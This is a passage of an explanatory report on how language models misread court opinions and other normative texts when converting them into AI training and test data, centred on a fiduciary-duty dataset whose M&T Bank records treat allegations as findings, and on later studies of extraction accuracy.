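# Errors introduced when language models turn legal and ethical texts into training data

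## Why legal and ethical texts are turned into training data

In a normative text, someone states what people should, may or must not do, or judges what somebody did. The main kinds are court opinions, professional codes of conduct and company policies. Their authors wrote them for human readers, but AI developers and researchers now also use them to teach AI systems how to behave.

Most training methods need that material in small, regular pieces: a situation with a verdict, a question with a good answer, or a rule in one sentence. To produce these pieces, researchers give the text to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and instruct it to fill in a set of fields or write out rules and examples. This report calls the conversion extraction and the language model that does it the extractor. The trained agent is the AI system that later learns from the extractor's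 records. It learns from these records rather than the judge's own text, so it receives the extractor's mistakes as if the judge had written them.

### Three kinds of source

A judge expresses a norm by deciding a dispute. The legal researcher Nicholas Caputo describes this process in simplified form in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025). A customer slips on a shop floor and sues for negligence. The judge identifies the legal questions and looks for an answer in statutes or the constitution, then in precedents, the earlier decisions that count as authority for later ones. She draws a pattern from the precedents and applies it to the facts. If they support more than one answer, she chooses on grounds such as justice or policy. She then gives her reasons, and her decision becomes a precedent.

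Lawyers separate the holding of a case (the rule it contributes) from its facts, though Caputo warns that the line is hard to draw. The opinion may not state a rule such as "shopkeepers must clear up spills promptly", so a reader has to work it out from who won, on which facts and for what reasons.

Codes of conduct are more direct, since a professional body states the duty. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) cites the rule against frivolous claims in the American Bar Association's code for lawyers. The choice between "must", "may" and "should" matters a great deal in a code because the words differ in normative force, meaning whether a statement obliges, forbids, permits or only recommends. Duties also depend on roles. A lawyer has separate duties to her client, her firm and the legal system, and must act so that they do not conflict.

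An organisation uses a policy document to set rules for its own staff, customers or products. Terms of service are policies, and so are the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should act. Breaking a policy is not necessarily illegal, but the policy still binds people because the organisation controls something they want, such as a job or an account.

### How a model learns from examples and rewards

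Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of general text, from which it learns statistical patterns. They then adapt the model for its intended use.

One way to do so is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair prompts with answers that they consider good, and the training program changes the model's internal numbers to make those answers more probable for similar prompts. If some of the answers are bad, the model learns to imitate them just as readily.

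Reinforcement learning can train a system without model answers. The system writes a reply or takes a step in a task, then receives a reward, which is a number or verdict that rates the action. Over many rounds, training makes highly rewarded kinds of action more likely. The reward can come from a person, a simple program that checks the result or, often, another language model. This judge model scores the output against a list of written criteria or picks the better of two outputs. According to Kolt and colleagues, the developers of systems like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combine human and AI feedback, and measure outputs against specifications they have usually written themselves.

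A reward only approximates what people want. John Nay, who works on legal informatics at Stanford, argues in *Law Informs Code* (2023) that nobody can write down the value of every action in every possible situation, so developers score a small subset and rely on the agent to generalise from it. If the scores omit something people care about, the training doesn't push the agent to respect it. Nay proposes law as a source of far more scored situations than any developer could invent.

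### Where extracted material enters

Material that an extractor has taken from a normative text can enter the development of an AI system in four places.

- Test labels. Researchers put a question to the agent and compare its answer with the one that the extractor took from the text. A wrong label misstates how good the agent is, but leaves the agent as it was.
- Rewards. The extractor records what someone did and whether the court approved, and the approval becomes the score for that action. Nay has built a system of this kind for the duties of people who manage other people's money.
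- Written examples. The extractor turns the text into questions and good answers, or into short scenes of proper conduct, for supervised fine-tuning. Some training methods start from nothing more than a policy document.
- The rules that a judge model applies. One faulty rule can then affect every verdict that the judge model reaches under it.

The last of these has a well-known precedent, though people, not an extractor, chose the material. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a "constitution", a list of principles for training its model Claude. Kolt and colleagues note that some of the principles came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Anthropic's later version does not incorporate these texts.

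The same collection can supply both training and test data. *Context Reasoner* (2025), a reinforcement-learning study of privacy and safety compliance, turned 6,348 real cases with known outcomes into legal questions and used four-fifths for training and one-fifth for testing. The cases fall under the European Union's data protection law, its AI Act and the American health privacy law HIPAA. Splitting a collection this way is normal practice, but it can hide errors when an extractor supplied the answers. If the extractor consistently misread one type of case, the same error appears in both the training and test data, and the agent scores well by repeating it.

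Pretraining collections also contain large amounts of case law, legislation and legal commentary, so models learn from legal text even without extraction. This makes a model familiar with legal language but does not indicate which of the many arguments in an opinion it should act on.

### The case for law as a source of values

Kolt and colleagues use the name "legal alignment" for research on designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. The three approaches they describe are using the content of law as a target for a model's behavior, borrowing lawyers' methods of interpretation to guide its reasoning, and copying legal structures, such as a trustee's duty to act in the beneficiary's interest. Extracting training data from legal texts mostly serves the first approach.

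Developers could look for values elsewhere, such as in moral philosophy, surveys, or the judgements of workers paid to label situations as right or wrong. Nay objects that none of these has an accepted procedure for settling disagreement. Philosophers have not agreed on a theory, and even if they had, no institution could bind everyone affected to it. A company that built today's favoured theory into a model would have no public process for revising it. Polls depend heavily on wording and sampling, and seldom cover local or minor questions. A democratic legislature has recognised authority to choose between competing views and can amend its choice later. When people dispute what a law means, a court gives an answer that outsiders can look up.

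Companies already want to avoid liability, so Nay also expects them to adopt a law-abiding system more willingly than one that is less useful because it maximises somebody's idea of morality.

Kolt and colleagues apply the comparison to current practice in AI companies, where staff write the specifications with little public input and outsiders cannot inspect many of the leading reward models (the programs that produce the scores). Lawmaking is more open, at least in principle. Citizens comment on draft regulations and sit on juries, and officials often have to give reasons that a court can review.

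An earlier paper by Caputo, *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), takes the remaining argument, which concerns facts, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. If a town council forbids vehicles in the park, the ban clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, a pushchair, an ambulance answering an emergency, or an army truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial. Adding definitions does not remove the doubt, because each definition contains more words to argue over. In Hart's account, courts settle the doubtful cases one at a time, considering earlier decisions, and together these decisions gradually establish what the rule means in practice. A model that has only the rule must rely on whatever sense of "vehicle" it learned in pretraining. The same applies to "fairness" or "good for humanity", which have far more doubtful cases.

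Caputo also cites the legal theorist Cass Sunstein's point that people who disagree about principles can often agree on the right result in a particular case, each for their own reasons. A body of decided cases can therefore preserve agreement that a list of abstract values would leave out.

These are good reasons to want legal material, and decided cases already have roughly the form that training needs, because each pairs a situation with a judgment on it. But these reasons are not evidence that a model trained on such material behaves better. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* states explicitly that its own proposal still needs to be tested empirically.

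### The reply: political power and minimum standards

The advocates concede that law can be unjust. Nay says law partly reflects "historically contingent political power" and warns that many past legal decisions express institutional prejudice. Legislatures have written slavery and racial discrimination into law. Kolt and colleagues say a properly aligned system would not comply with such laws, but they leave harder cases open, such as a tax law that mostly harms a minority too weak to change it. Letting an agent choose which laws to follow also creates risks.

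Law also does not address many serious ethical questions, and a person can be thoroughly unkind without breaking it. Kolt and colleagues therefore describe legal alignment as a "lower bound", necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient. Nay likewise accepts, in the shorter restatement *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, that developers will need ethics where the law is prejudiced or does not address a question. Strict obedience to the law can also be wrong. Most people approve of a driver who breaks the speed limit in a medical emergency, and some acts of civil disobedience look admirable in hindsight.

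*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) raises a more awkward objection. Legal systems differ and sometimes conflict, so "the law" is not a single, stable proxy for what a society values. A system that can tell the letter of the law from its spirit must also already reason in moral or social terms, which brings back the disputes that advocates of using law hoped to avoid. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly thought that readers need values to make sense of legal language at all, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* recounts. If so, an extractor has to interpret a judicial opinion to get a norm out of it, and its interpretation draws on values that no legislature chose.

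These objections seriously weaken the idea that law is a full account of right conduct. They do much less to weaken the modest version, in which law supplies minimum standards and a stock of worked cases. The argument from legitimacy also applies unevenly to the three kinds of source, because it relies on legislatures and courts. A professional body answers mainly to its members and a company to its owners, so a rule from a corporate policy may be very concrete and still have no democratic backing.

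### Why a model does the conversion

Nay claims that law is the most legitimate source available only "if properly parsed". Lawyers could do the parsing, but there is too much of it. Nay hopes for millions of records, perhaps billions, and doubts that "expensive legal experts" could ever label enough to train a large neural network. At fifteen minutes per opinion and 2,000 hours a year, one lawyer would need 125 years to parse a million opinions. A language model can process such volumes easily. For *Context Reasoner*, OpenAI's GPT-4o constructed a database of 268,000 entries, each recording a sender of information, the person it concerns and the recipient.

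Nay would reserve the experts for checking. They label a sample by hand and agree on reference labels, which are used to measure how often the extractor is right. Most of the remaining records are used for training without a lawyer reading them.

The quality of the training data then depends on fidelity, the degree to which a record has the same content as its source. For example, a code for accountants might contain the sentence "An accountant may report a client's suspected fraud to the regulator." The extractor has to fit this sentence into a schema, a fixed set of fields and permitted values. In this case, the fields are the person, the action and the normative force.

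- Faithful: accountant; report a client's suspected fraud to the regulator; permitted.
- Unfaithful: accountant; report a client's suspected fraud to the regulator; required.

Both records are complete, and software that checks only the format would accept either. But an agent that learned from the unfaithful record would count an accountant's silence as a breach, although the code leaves that choice to the accountant. Fidelity does not depend on whether the norm is good. A faithful record of an unjust law preserves the injustice, so an extractor that softened the law would be making an error, even if the result were welcome.

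## How court opinions become records of situation, action and reward

A lawyer could quickly check the record of the accountant's rule, which is a single sentence. But a court opinion can run to dozens of pages, in which the judge repeats each side's claims, discusses other cases, and decides some questions while leaving others open. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) gives an early and unusually full account of how to turn such opinions into reward data, and includes a complete sample of the output.

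The paper is about fiduciary duty. A fiduciary manages money or other affairs for someone else and must put that person's interests first. American pension law, for example, requires the fiduciaries of a retirement plan to run it solely in the interest of its members, with the care and skill of a prudent person who knows the business. The law doesn't list which investments to buy, so courts decide case by case whether a fiduciary's conduct met this standard.

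Nay thinks this vagueness is useful for instructing AI systems. In the paper's illustration, a woman asks an AI adviser to maximise her wealth at retirement, and the adviser picks a reckless strategy because it has the highest expected return. The designers change the goal to a high probability of a comfortable minimum. The next version makes her rich on paper, but nobody could sell her assets without collapsing their price. Nay proposes adding the words "serve as a fiduciary to me", which bring in what courts have already decided a fiduciary must not do. This only works if the model knows what the duty requires. Nay set out to measure whether models know this, and proposed that developers could later train agents on the same kind of material.

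### From 18,000 opinions to about 500

Nay gave each record three fields: the state (the circumstances), the action (what somebody did) and the "legal reward" (the court's view of the action). Nay converted the opinions into records in six steps.

1. Fastcase, a legal data company, exported the full text of more than 18,000 opinions that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty. They came from US federal district courts and state courts and dated from January 2018 to December 2022.
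2. Nay kept the 1,000 opinions that discussed fiduciary duties most extensively.
3. The extractor, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, read each opinion in pieces, because whole opinions were far too long for it. A running memory of the earlier pieces helped it keep track of who the fiduciary was and what had happened.
4. For each event, in order of time, the extractor wrote a state, an action and a legal reward. Its instructions were to leave out text unrelated to the facts, such as discussion of other cases. It went back over its results to make them shorter and more accurate.
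5. The extractor then "reflected" on the quality of its own output. Nay dropped the opinions for which it was not confident that the results would help to describe real fiduciary obligations. Just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each.
6. Further processing sorted the legal rewards into positive, negative and unsure, and matched the names in them to the people and companies in the other two fields.

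Seven steps for each of 500 opinions makes roughly 3,500 records, which fits Nay's description of "thousands of evaluation labels".

Several of these steps could introduce errors. Nay selected opinions for how much they discussed fiduciary duties, but a judge can write thirty pages about the duties of trustees and decide only that the lawsuit may continue. The instruction to skip other cases could also cause errors. Judges usually explain what they are assuming and what they are deciding in a paragraph full of citations, so an extractor that followed the instruction well might discard the passage that shows whether the facts were assumed or decided. Nay does not print the prompts, so this is only a plausible cause of error.

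The reflection step offers little protection against errors. As Nay describes it, the extractor received its own results without the opinion, so it could not compare the two. Even with the opinion, a model that had misunderstood a passage once might well misunderstand it again.

The schema causes a separate problem by using "unsure" both when the court declined to judge the conduct and when the extractor could not tell what the court thought. A lawyer would want to keep these apart, because a judge who says that a question must wait for the evidence has clearly declined to answer it for now.

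### What the 78% measures

Nay tested language models by showing them the state and action from a record, hiding the legal reward, and asking whether the court's view was positive, negative or unsure. The models received no worked examples. Curie, a small OpenAI model from 2020, matched 27% of the labels. The later text-davinci-002 matched 73%, and its successor text-davinci-003 matched 78%. Nay also asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, but curie produced no ratings. On answers they rated above 50, text-davinci-003 matched 81% and text-davinci-002 matched 76%.

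Nay scored the models only on records labelled positive or negative. The two labels were about equally common, so always giving one of them as the answer would score around 50%. The models could also answer "unsure", which was never correct on these records. Guessing at random among the three answers would score about 33%, and curie scored lower.

Leaving out the "unsure" records makes the scores easier to interpret, but the test no longer measures whether a model can recognise when a court has not judged the conduct, which is an important skill for any competent reader of court opinions. None of the scored questions had that as its answer, so a model without this skill could in principle have scored 100%.

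The larger problem is that text-davinci-003, the model with the best score, had also written the labels. It wrote them after reading the opinions, then tried in the test to guess them from short summaries it had also written. The 78% is therefore how often the model matched its own earlier labels when it had less information. Its rate of agreement with the courts was unknown, because nobody had yet reported how often the labels matched the courts' decisions.

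Wrong labels mean that the model's accuracy could be above or below its 78% agreement with the labels. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong and that every court took a view. If the model repeats all the mistakes in the labels, 10 of its 78 points come from agreeing with errors, and it is right about the court 68% of the time. If it repeats none of them, it may be right as often as 88% of the time. In general, with a share *w* of wrong labels and a score of *a*, the accuracy against the court can lie anywhere from *a* − *w* to *a* + *w*, as long as *w* is no larger than the share of disagreements. When the same model writes the labels and takes the test, shared mistakes are more likely, which pushes its accuracy towards the lower end. Where a court took no view, neither "positive" nor "negative" is correct and the calculation does not apply.

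The wording of the records may also reveal the labels. In the sample that Nay prints, every negatively labelled action contains an unflattering word or comparison, either that somebody "failed" to do something or that they chose funds that were "costlier", "higher-cost" or "poor-performing". The one action labelled "unsure" is worded neutrally. A model could guess most of these labels from tone, with no knowledge of fiduciary law. Rewriting the actions in neutral language and running the test again would check for this, but the paper reports no such control.

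Nay gives reasons to trust labels written by a model. One is a study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which people agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels on test questions that language models had generated. Another is that the fiduciary labels come from official court opinions, which Nay counts among the most trustworthy labelled data available. The study is weaker evidence for labels taken from court opinions, because checking one requires reading the opinion, while a person can check a label on a short invented question by reading only the question. The records are as trustworthy as the opinions only if the model extracted them faithfully.

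Nay takes the rise from 27% to 78% as a sign that understanding of legal standards improves as models improve. The jump from curie to text-davinci-002 is large enough that some of it probably reflects a real gain, even if only in following instructions and reading carefully. The last five points are harder to interpret, because text-davinci-003 may have understood fiduciary duty better than its predecessor or may have benefited from being tested on its own labels. Testing the models on labels written by lawyers would distinguish between these explanations.

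### The promised review

Nay calls the results "initial, provisional" and reports that a team of paralegals was reviewing the records and would correct them by hand where necessary. Once the review was finished and the collection was larger, Nay intended to release a "fiduciary duty understanding" dataset, with new scores for more models.

LawInformedAI, a group on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that includes Nay, lists a dataset called "fiduciary_concatenated" with about 27,000 rows, last updated on 22 June 2023. It is nearly eight times the size of the original set, which fits the plan for a larger one, but it is unclear whether this is the promised dataset or whether paralegals corrected it. Nay does not appear to have published what the paralegals found. The group also lists a reward model from April 2023. It is unclear whether that model was trained on the fiduciary records, but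 the listing suggests that people around the project had begun to move from testing models to training them.

Without the paralegals' results, the best available evidence of label quality is the paper's sample. Its six records concern a well-reported lawsuit, so readers can compare them with what the judge decided.

### The M&T Bank sample

The sample concerns M&T Bank, a company based in Buffalo, New York, and its 401(k) plan. In a 401(k) plan, employees put part of their pay into investments chosen from a menu that the plan offers. The first of the six records has the bank appointing or removing members of the committee that ran the plan, and the label is "unsure". In the other five, the bank:

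- added six expensive and badly performing funds from Wilmington Trust, a company it had bought;
- left employees in costlier funds when cheaper shares offered an identical service;
- failed, together with its board, to review the trustees' performance;
- offered its own mutual funds when it could have offered cheaper collective trusts, another form of pooled investment;
- failed to monitor the plan's investments.

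Each of these five carries the same verdict, that the action is "negative" in the eyes of the court.

Nay does not name the opinion, but it is almost certainly the ruling of 11 September 2018 in *In re M&T Bank Corporation ERISA Litigation*, by Chief Judge Frank Geraci of the federal district court for western New York. (ERISA is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, the main American law on workplace pensions.) The bank, plan, committee, complaints and language all match. PLANSPONSOR's *Judge Moves Forward Some Claims in M&T Bank Proprietary Funds Suit*, a trade-press report of the ruling, describes the Wilmington funds and the failure to get the cheapest shares in the same words as the records, and attributes those words to the plaintiffs. It also quotes a passage of the opinion about a board that "appointed or removed members of the Committee", and that passage reappears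 in the record labelled "unsure".

The identification is based on these matches, not on a citation in the paper. Judges issued other orders in the same case within the five years that Nay's collection covers, including approvals of a settlement in 2020. If one of those orders were the source, the negative labels would be no more reliable, because a judge approving a settlement decides whether its terms are fair, not who was at fault.

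### Allegations and findings

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges what the defendant did. Jacqueline Allen, a former member of the M&T plan, filed one in September 2016. The list of parties in Leagle's *In re M&T Bank Corporation ERISA Litigation* shows that the court later joined her suit to the main case. Allen's *Complaint* (2016) already contains much of what the five negative records describe. She accuses the defendants of keeping costly in-house funds, failing to offer collective trusts and failing to monitor the people who ran the plan. She makes some of these accusations "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

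The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, without weighing evidence, and asks whether the law would then give them a claim. Applying this test to the M&T case, Geraci held that it was enough for the employees to allege "facts that, if proved, would show" that a proper investigation would have warned a reasonable fiduciary against the funds, PLANSPONSOR reports.

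The meaning of a sentence in a court opinion depends on the lawsuit's procedural stage. For example, in a ruling on a motion to dismiss, "The trustees failed to review the funds" means that the plaintiffs say so and the judge is assuming it for now. If the case continues, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses, and either side can then ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. In a summary judgment ruling, the same sentence may mean that nobody disputes the point, or only that a jury could reasonably believe it. After a trial without a jury, the sentence is a finding, which means the judge has heard the evidence and concluded that the trustees did fail to review the funds.

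Judges often state once, at the start of the background section, that the facts come from the complaint, and then narrate them without repeating "the plaintiffs allege." A lawyer who starts reading in the middle of the opinion knows to look back for that statement. When a language model processes the opinion in pieces, the statement and the narrative may never appear in the same piece, so the model may record allegations as established facts.

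### The records beside the ruling

Judge Geraci agreed with the defendants that M&T Bank was not a fiduciary of the plan and dismissed the claim that it had breached a fiduciary duty. The employees had relied on a doctrine that holds employers responsible for their employees' acts. They argued that the bank was a fiduciary because its board chose the committee's members, but the judge rejected this argument. Castro-Pagan (2018), in *M&T Bank Workers Advance Suit Over In-House 401(k) Investments*, reports that the suit went ahead against the committee and its members. Mealey's (2018), a legal news service, reports that the judge dismissed the fiduciary claims against the company defendants and let the remaining claims continue.

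| Error | Record | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation taken for finding | M&T Bank added six "expensive, poor-performing" funds: negative | The description came from the plaintiffs. The judge let the claim continue without deciding whether it was true. |
| Wrong party judged | M&T Bank failed to monitor the plan's investments: negative | M&T Bank was not a fiduciary of the plan. The suit continued against the committee and its members. |
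| Procedural stage lost | M&T Bank left employees in costlier funds: negative | There might have been good reasons for the cost. The judge left that question for summary judgment. |
| Decision missed | M&T Bank appointed or removed committee members: unsure | The board's power to do this did not make the bank a fiduciary. |

All five negative records present an allegation as a finding, attribute the fault to the bank and omit the stage of the case. Judge Geraci explicitly limited what he was deciding. The defendants had argued that the more expensive share classes were easier to buy and sell, and he wrote that the evidence might well show the defendants had prudent reasons. He left the factual disputes about collective trusts and other alternatives to mutual funds "for another day". He also called it premature to define exactly what the duty to monitor required, because that depends on the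 plan and the circumstances.

The record labelled "unsure" has a different error. The label is defensible as a verdict on whether the bank chose committee members well, since the judge did not consider that. But the bank's legal status depended on the board's power to appoint members, and the judge gave a clear answer on that issue, which the extractor did not capture. The test then excluded this record because of its label. The scored part of the M&T sample would have contained five statements that the court never made, and nothing about what the court decided about the bank.

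Some of the mistakes can be spotted without reading the opinion. The state field of the "unsure" record correctly identifies the committee as the plan's named fiduciary. In three of the negative records, the state field begins with "Plaintiffs allege", but the action field presents the same conduct as fact. The extractor evidently found the right information but did not use it when it wrote the labels. For every case, it also summarized whether the court thought a fiduciary duty was involved, but Nay does not describe using these summaries to check the labels.

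Other parts of the ruling did not fit naturally into the schema. For instance, the defendants argued that the employees had sued too late, because documents from January 2013 had already given them information about the funds' costs and performance. Geraci rejected this argument for the time being because the documents did not contain enough information about the alternatives. His decision about when the employees could sue has no bearing on whether anyone managed the money properly, but an extractor with three fields to fill could easily record it as a point against the defendants because they lost the argument.

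### Whether it matters that the facts were only alleged

Someone could defend the negative labels by arguing that training data does not have to be true. Law teachers often use invented cases. If a judge rules that certain conduct would be a breach, an agent can learn from the ruling whether or not the conduct happened. On this view, the extractor recorded the norm correctly even though it was wrong about what happened.

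The defence is partly right. When a judge dismisses a claim because the alleged conduct would be lawful even if it had occurred, the ruling does judge that conduct, and a record of it could be useful. A refusal to dismiss establishes much less, only that the claim is plausible enough to deserve an answer. In the M&T case, the answer depended on facts that nobody had yet established, such as why the committee had chosen the more expensive shares. An agent that learned that choosing an expensive share class is a breach would be more certain than the judge was. The defence also doesn't justify naming the wrong party. The judge assumed that every allegation was true and still ruled that the bank owed the employees no fiduciary duty, so the records attribute a breach to a party that didn't have the duty.

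A more faithful record of the claim about share classes would list the committee as the actor, the plaintiffs as the source of the facts, and "allowed to continue, conduct not judged" as the outcome. Nay's schema had no field for the source of the facts or the stage of the case. Its best available label was "unsure", which would have kept the record out of the test.

The later history of the case does not show that the labels were right either. Law360's *In re: M&T Bank Corporation ERISA Litigation*, a timeline of the suit, runs from the 2018 ruling to a request for class certification in March 2019 and preliminary approval of a settlement in April 2020. PLANSPONSOR's *M&T Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million to Settle Self-Dealing Suit* reports that the bank or its insurers would pay $20,850,000 into a fund for the employees. Bloomberg Law dates the final approval to 3 September 2020. A payment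 of that size may suggest that the claims had substance, but companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. Even if the bank did behave badly, the records were supposed to report what the court thought, and the court had not reached that conclusion.

One sample cannot give an error rate for 3,500 records. It may be unusually bad, though authors seldom pick their worst output as an illustration. A model from 2022 produced it, and the accuracy of today's much better models on court decisions is a separate question. But the situation behind the errors is very common. Fagan (2025), in *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law*, cites research by Yun-chien Chang and Daniel Klerman which found that fewer than 5% of US federal court cases go to trial. Most of the others end in settlement or dismissal. A large collection of trial court opinions will therefore contain many that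 judges wrote before anyone had proved anything.

### How the sample reached a law review

Frank Fagan, a law professor in Houston, uses Nay's experiment in his article for the *Tennessee Law Review* as evidence that language models are quickly learning to apply legal standards. He reprints the first three M&T records without comparing them with the case. He writes that in these records "the learning of a legal standard takes place", and infers that models will eventually apply such standards as skillfully as a judge.

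The reprint also introduces mistakes. In the record about more expensive funds, the negative verdict now applies to M&T Bank "and its Board of Directors", but Nay's version names only the bank. The article credits the 78% to GPT-4, which OpenAI released two months after Nay's paper. It says the test measured whether a model can tell that a fiduciary obligation exists, but the models were predicting whether the court approved of an action. Elsewhere it treats the 78% as consistent with GPT-4's results on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks for which law professors wrote the correct answers. The two figures are close, but lawyers did not write the answer key behind the 78%.

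An answer counted as correct when it matched the label that text-davinci-003 had written. No judge took part in the scoring, although Fagan says an answer counted as correct "if most judges would have found an obligation".

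## How accurately models read court decisions

The M&T Bank records numbered only six and came from a 2022 model. Researchers have since tested newer models on hundreds or thousands of court decisions, usually by comparing the models' answers with reference labels from lawyers or law students. Scores range from 16% to 100%, depending heavily on what the model has to extract.

*Automating Transparency Mechanisms in the Judicial System Using LLMs* (Shastri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes several things that make court files hard for a model to read. One is the need for synthesis, when the answer is spread over several passages or documents. Another is the need for inference, when the answer follows from the text by logic or law but is not stated in it. A model often needs to do both to work out whether a court disapproved of someone's conduct, though it needs neither to find the date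 of a judgment.

### Dates, parties and outcomes

Some of the highest scores are for reading judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal claims. In *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models*, Ribeiro de Faria, Xie and Steffek (2024) had GPT-4 extract eight fields from 260 judgments. A legal expert marked each answer right or wrong under a law professor's supervision.

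| Field | Correct |
|---|---|
| Statutes cited | 100% |
| Precedents cited | 100% |
| Outcome, in the model's own words | 99.6% |
| Detailed orders and remedies | 99.6% |
| Reasons for the decision | 99.6% |
| Claims | 98.1% |
| Facts | 94.2% |
| Outcome, as one of four labels | 91.2% |

GPT-4 described outcomes almost perfectly in free text and did worst when it had to choose among "claimant wins", "claimant partly wins", "claimant loses" and "other". In 16 of its roughly 23 mistakes with these labels, the claimant had withdrawn the claim and GPT-4 chose "other" where the researchers wanted "claimant loses". They regard this as inconsistent labelling more than misreading, because GPT-4 labelled most withdrawals the way they wanted.

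The labels also raised the same difficulty as the M&T case. A tribunal sometimes decides only that a claim may go on to a final hearing, and it is unclear whether the claimant has "won". The researchers chose to label such rulings "other". While they were still refining their instructions, GPT-4 labelled one such ruling "other" but classified similar ones as won or lost.

These judgments were easy to read because 163 of the 260 were a single page long, the tribunal's rules prescribe what a judgment must contain, and there were no dissents. The marking was also fairly generous. The expert judged whether GPT-4's answer was acceptable, which tends to produce higher scores than comparing it with an answer written beforehand. If a judgment gave no facts, GPT-4 got full credit for reporting that there were none. On the 124 judgments with enough content to be useful for predicting outcomes, accuracy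 on the facts was 91.9%. Accuracy on the reasons was almost unchanged at 99.2%, so the judgments with little content do not explain that score.

Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues wanted GPT-4 to separate the events at the workplace from the events in the lawsuit, but they could not find a prompt that worked, so they accepted either kind of fact. In 26 of the judgments, the tribunal relied on a rule that lets it decide without hearing an employer who has not responded or does not contest the claim. GPT-4 left this out of the facts field in 17 of the 26. Someone who read only the facts and the outcome would see the worker's account and that the worker won, but not that nobody had argued the employer's side. The researchers counted these records as accurate, which was correct under their definition.

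Language models' annotations of court decisions are already used in other systems. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) used a language model to annotate about 19,000 tribunal cases, then used the annotations to build a benchmark for predicting who wins.

French appeal decisions gave similar results. Zambrano (2024), in *Case Law as Data*, tested Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 400 decisions, 100 each on psychiatric commitment, detention before deportation, wrongful dismissal and workplace harassment. In each of the first three groups, the model identified the appeal court's ruling with 99% accuracy using the better of two prompts. However, one answer was much more common than the other in these groups, so a program that always gave the more common answer would have scored between 80% and 88%.

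The harassment cases were more balanced, and the model scored 92% on them. In seven of its eight errors, it classified a rejected claim as successful, so it misread a fifth of the 35 rejections. Zambrano suspects that poor document quality caused the remaining errors. The model received only the first and last 2,000 characters of each decision, which normally include the ruling but little of the reasoning. Zambrano thinks this left out nothing important, because French judgments follow a standard structure. But the test shows little about how well the model would read the middle of a judgment.

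In Poland, a committee of judges marked several models on the entrance exam for a public procurement tribunal. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam Qualifying for the Member of the Polish National Board of Appeal* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 got more than 97% of dates, parties and procedural steps right. Averaged over all the models, accuracy in legal reasoning was below 40%. The exam required the models to write a judgment, which is harder than reading one, so the lower figure doesn't measure how accurately they extract information. But the committee noticed that GPT-4.1's judgments looked professional enough to convince a non-expert, and correct names and dates can make the rest of a document look more reliable than it is.

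### Models beside law students

In *Can GPT-4 Support Analysis of Textual Data…?* (Savelka, Ashley and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 analysed court opinions for passages that help to interpret a legal concept. Given the same kind of written guidelines that human annotators use, it performed about as well as trained law students.

In 2025, Iris Schepers and colleagues at the University of Groningen made a more detailed comparison of how trained law students, senior scholars and GPT-4o annotated decisions of the United Nations Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. According to the abstract and interview in the University of Groningen Library's *Open access publication in the spotlight* (2026), GPT-4o matched people on basic annotations and cost much less. It did worse at listing the legal sources that a decision cites. The citations it listed were nearly always right (high precision),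 but it missed many, especially complicated ones (weak recall). The students found more citations but made careless slips and formatted their answers inconsistently.

Missing items are harder to notice than wrong ones, because a reviewer can check each listed citation against the decision but has to read the whole decision to find what the list leaves out. GPT-4o's answers also varied when the researchers repeated a prompt. Schepers's group relied only on answers that several legal and computational experts had produced and reviewed, and did not treat the students' or the model's answers as the truth. In the interview, Schepers says that AI systems' mistakes have become less obvious as the systems have improved.

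### Lawma and the spread between fields

*Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test so far. It contains 260 multiple-choice tasks built from two databases that political scientists have maintained for decades. One covers the US Supreme Court since 1946, and the other covers the federal courts of appeals from 1925 to 1988. For each decision, human coders had recorded details such as the subject of the case, the court it came from, whether the judges affirmed or reversed, and whether the result was politically "liberal" or "conservative". The researchers limited how often the most common answer could be correct, so a program that always picked it would score only 40%.

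The best general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 78%. GPT-4.5 scored 76% and GPT-4o 74%. The researchers also fine-tuned a small open model with 8 billion parameters on the databases' own labels. This model, Lawma 8B, scored 87%. The older GPT-4 appears only in the paper's additional comparisons. In the one that gives each task equal weight, GPT-4's average accuracy was 63% and Lawma's was 80%.

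These results are dated, since the newest model tested is from February 2025 and nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models on the same tasks. The wide variation in accuracy between fields is a more durable finding. Llama 3.3 70B scored 71% overall, but on 88 of the 260 tasks it did not clearly beat the program that always gives the most common answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than that program at identifying the political direction of a lower court's decision from a Supreme Court opinion.

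For some fields, the databases also record how often two human coders agreed, which gives a rough ceiling for any model's accuracy. On the general subject of an appeal, coders agreed 97.6% of the time and Lawma was right 93.2% of the time. On the two fields for political direction, coders agreed 94% and 86% of the time, but Lawma was right only 80.5% and 67.5% of the time. The gap was therefore much wider on political direction than on subject matter, even though Lawma had been trained on thousands of examples.

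Questions that require little judgment can also be difficult for models. In 7% of cases, Lawma misidentified which regional court had decided an appeal, even though coders always agreed on the answer.

### Repeatable answers can be wrong

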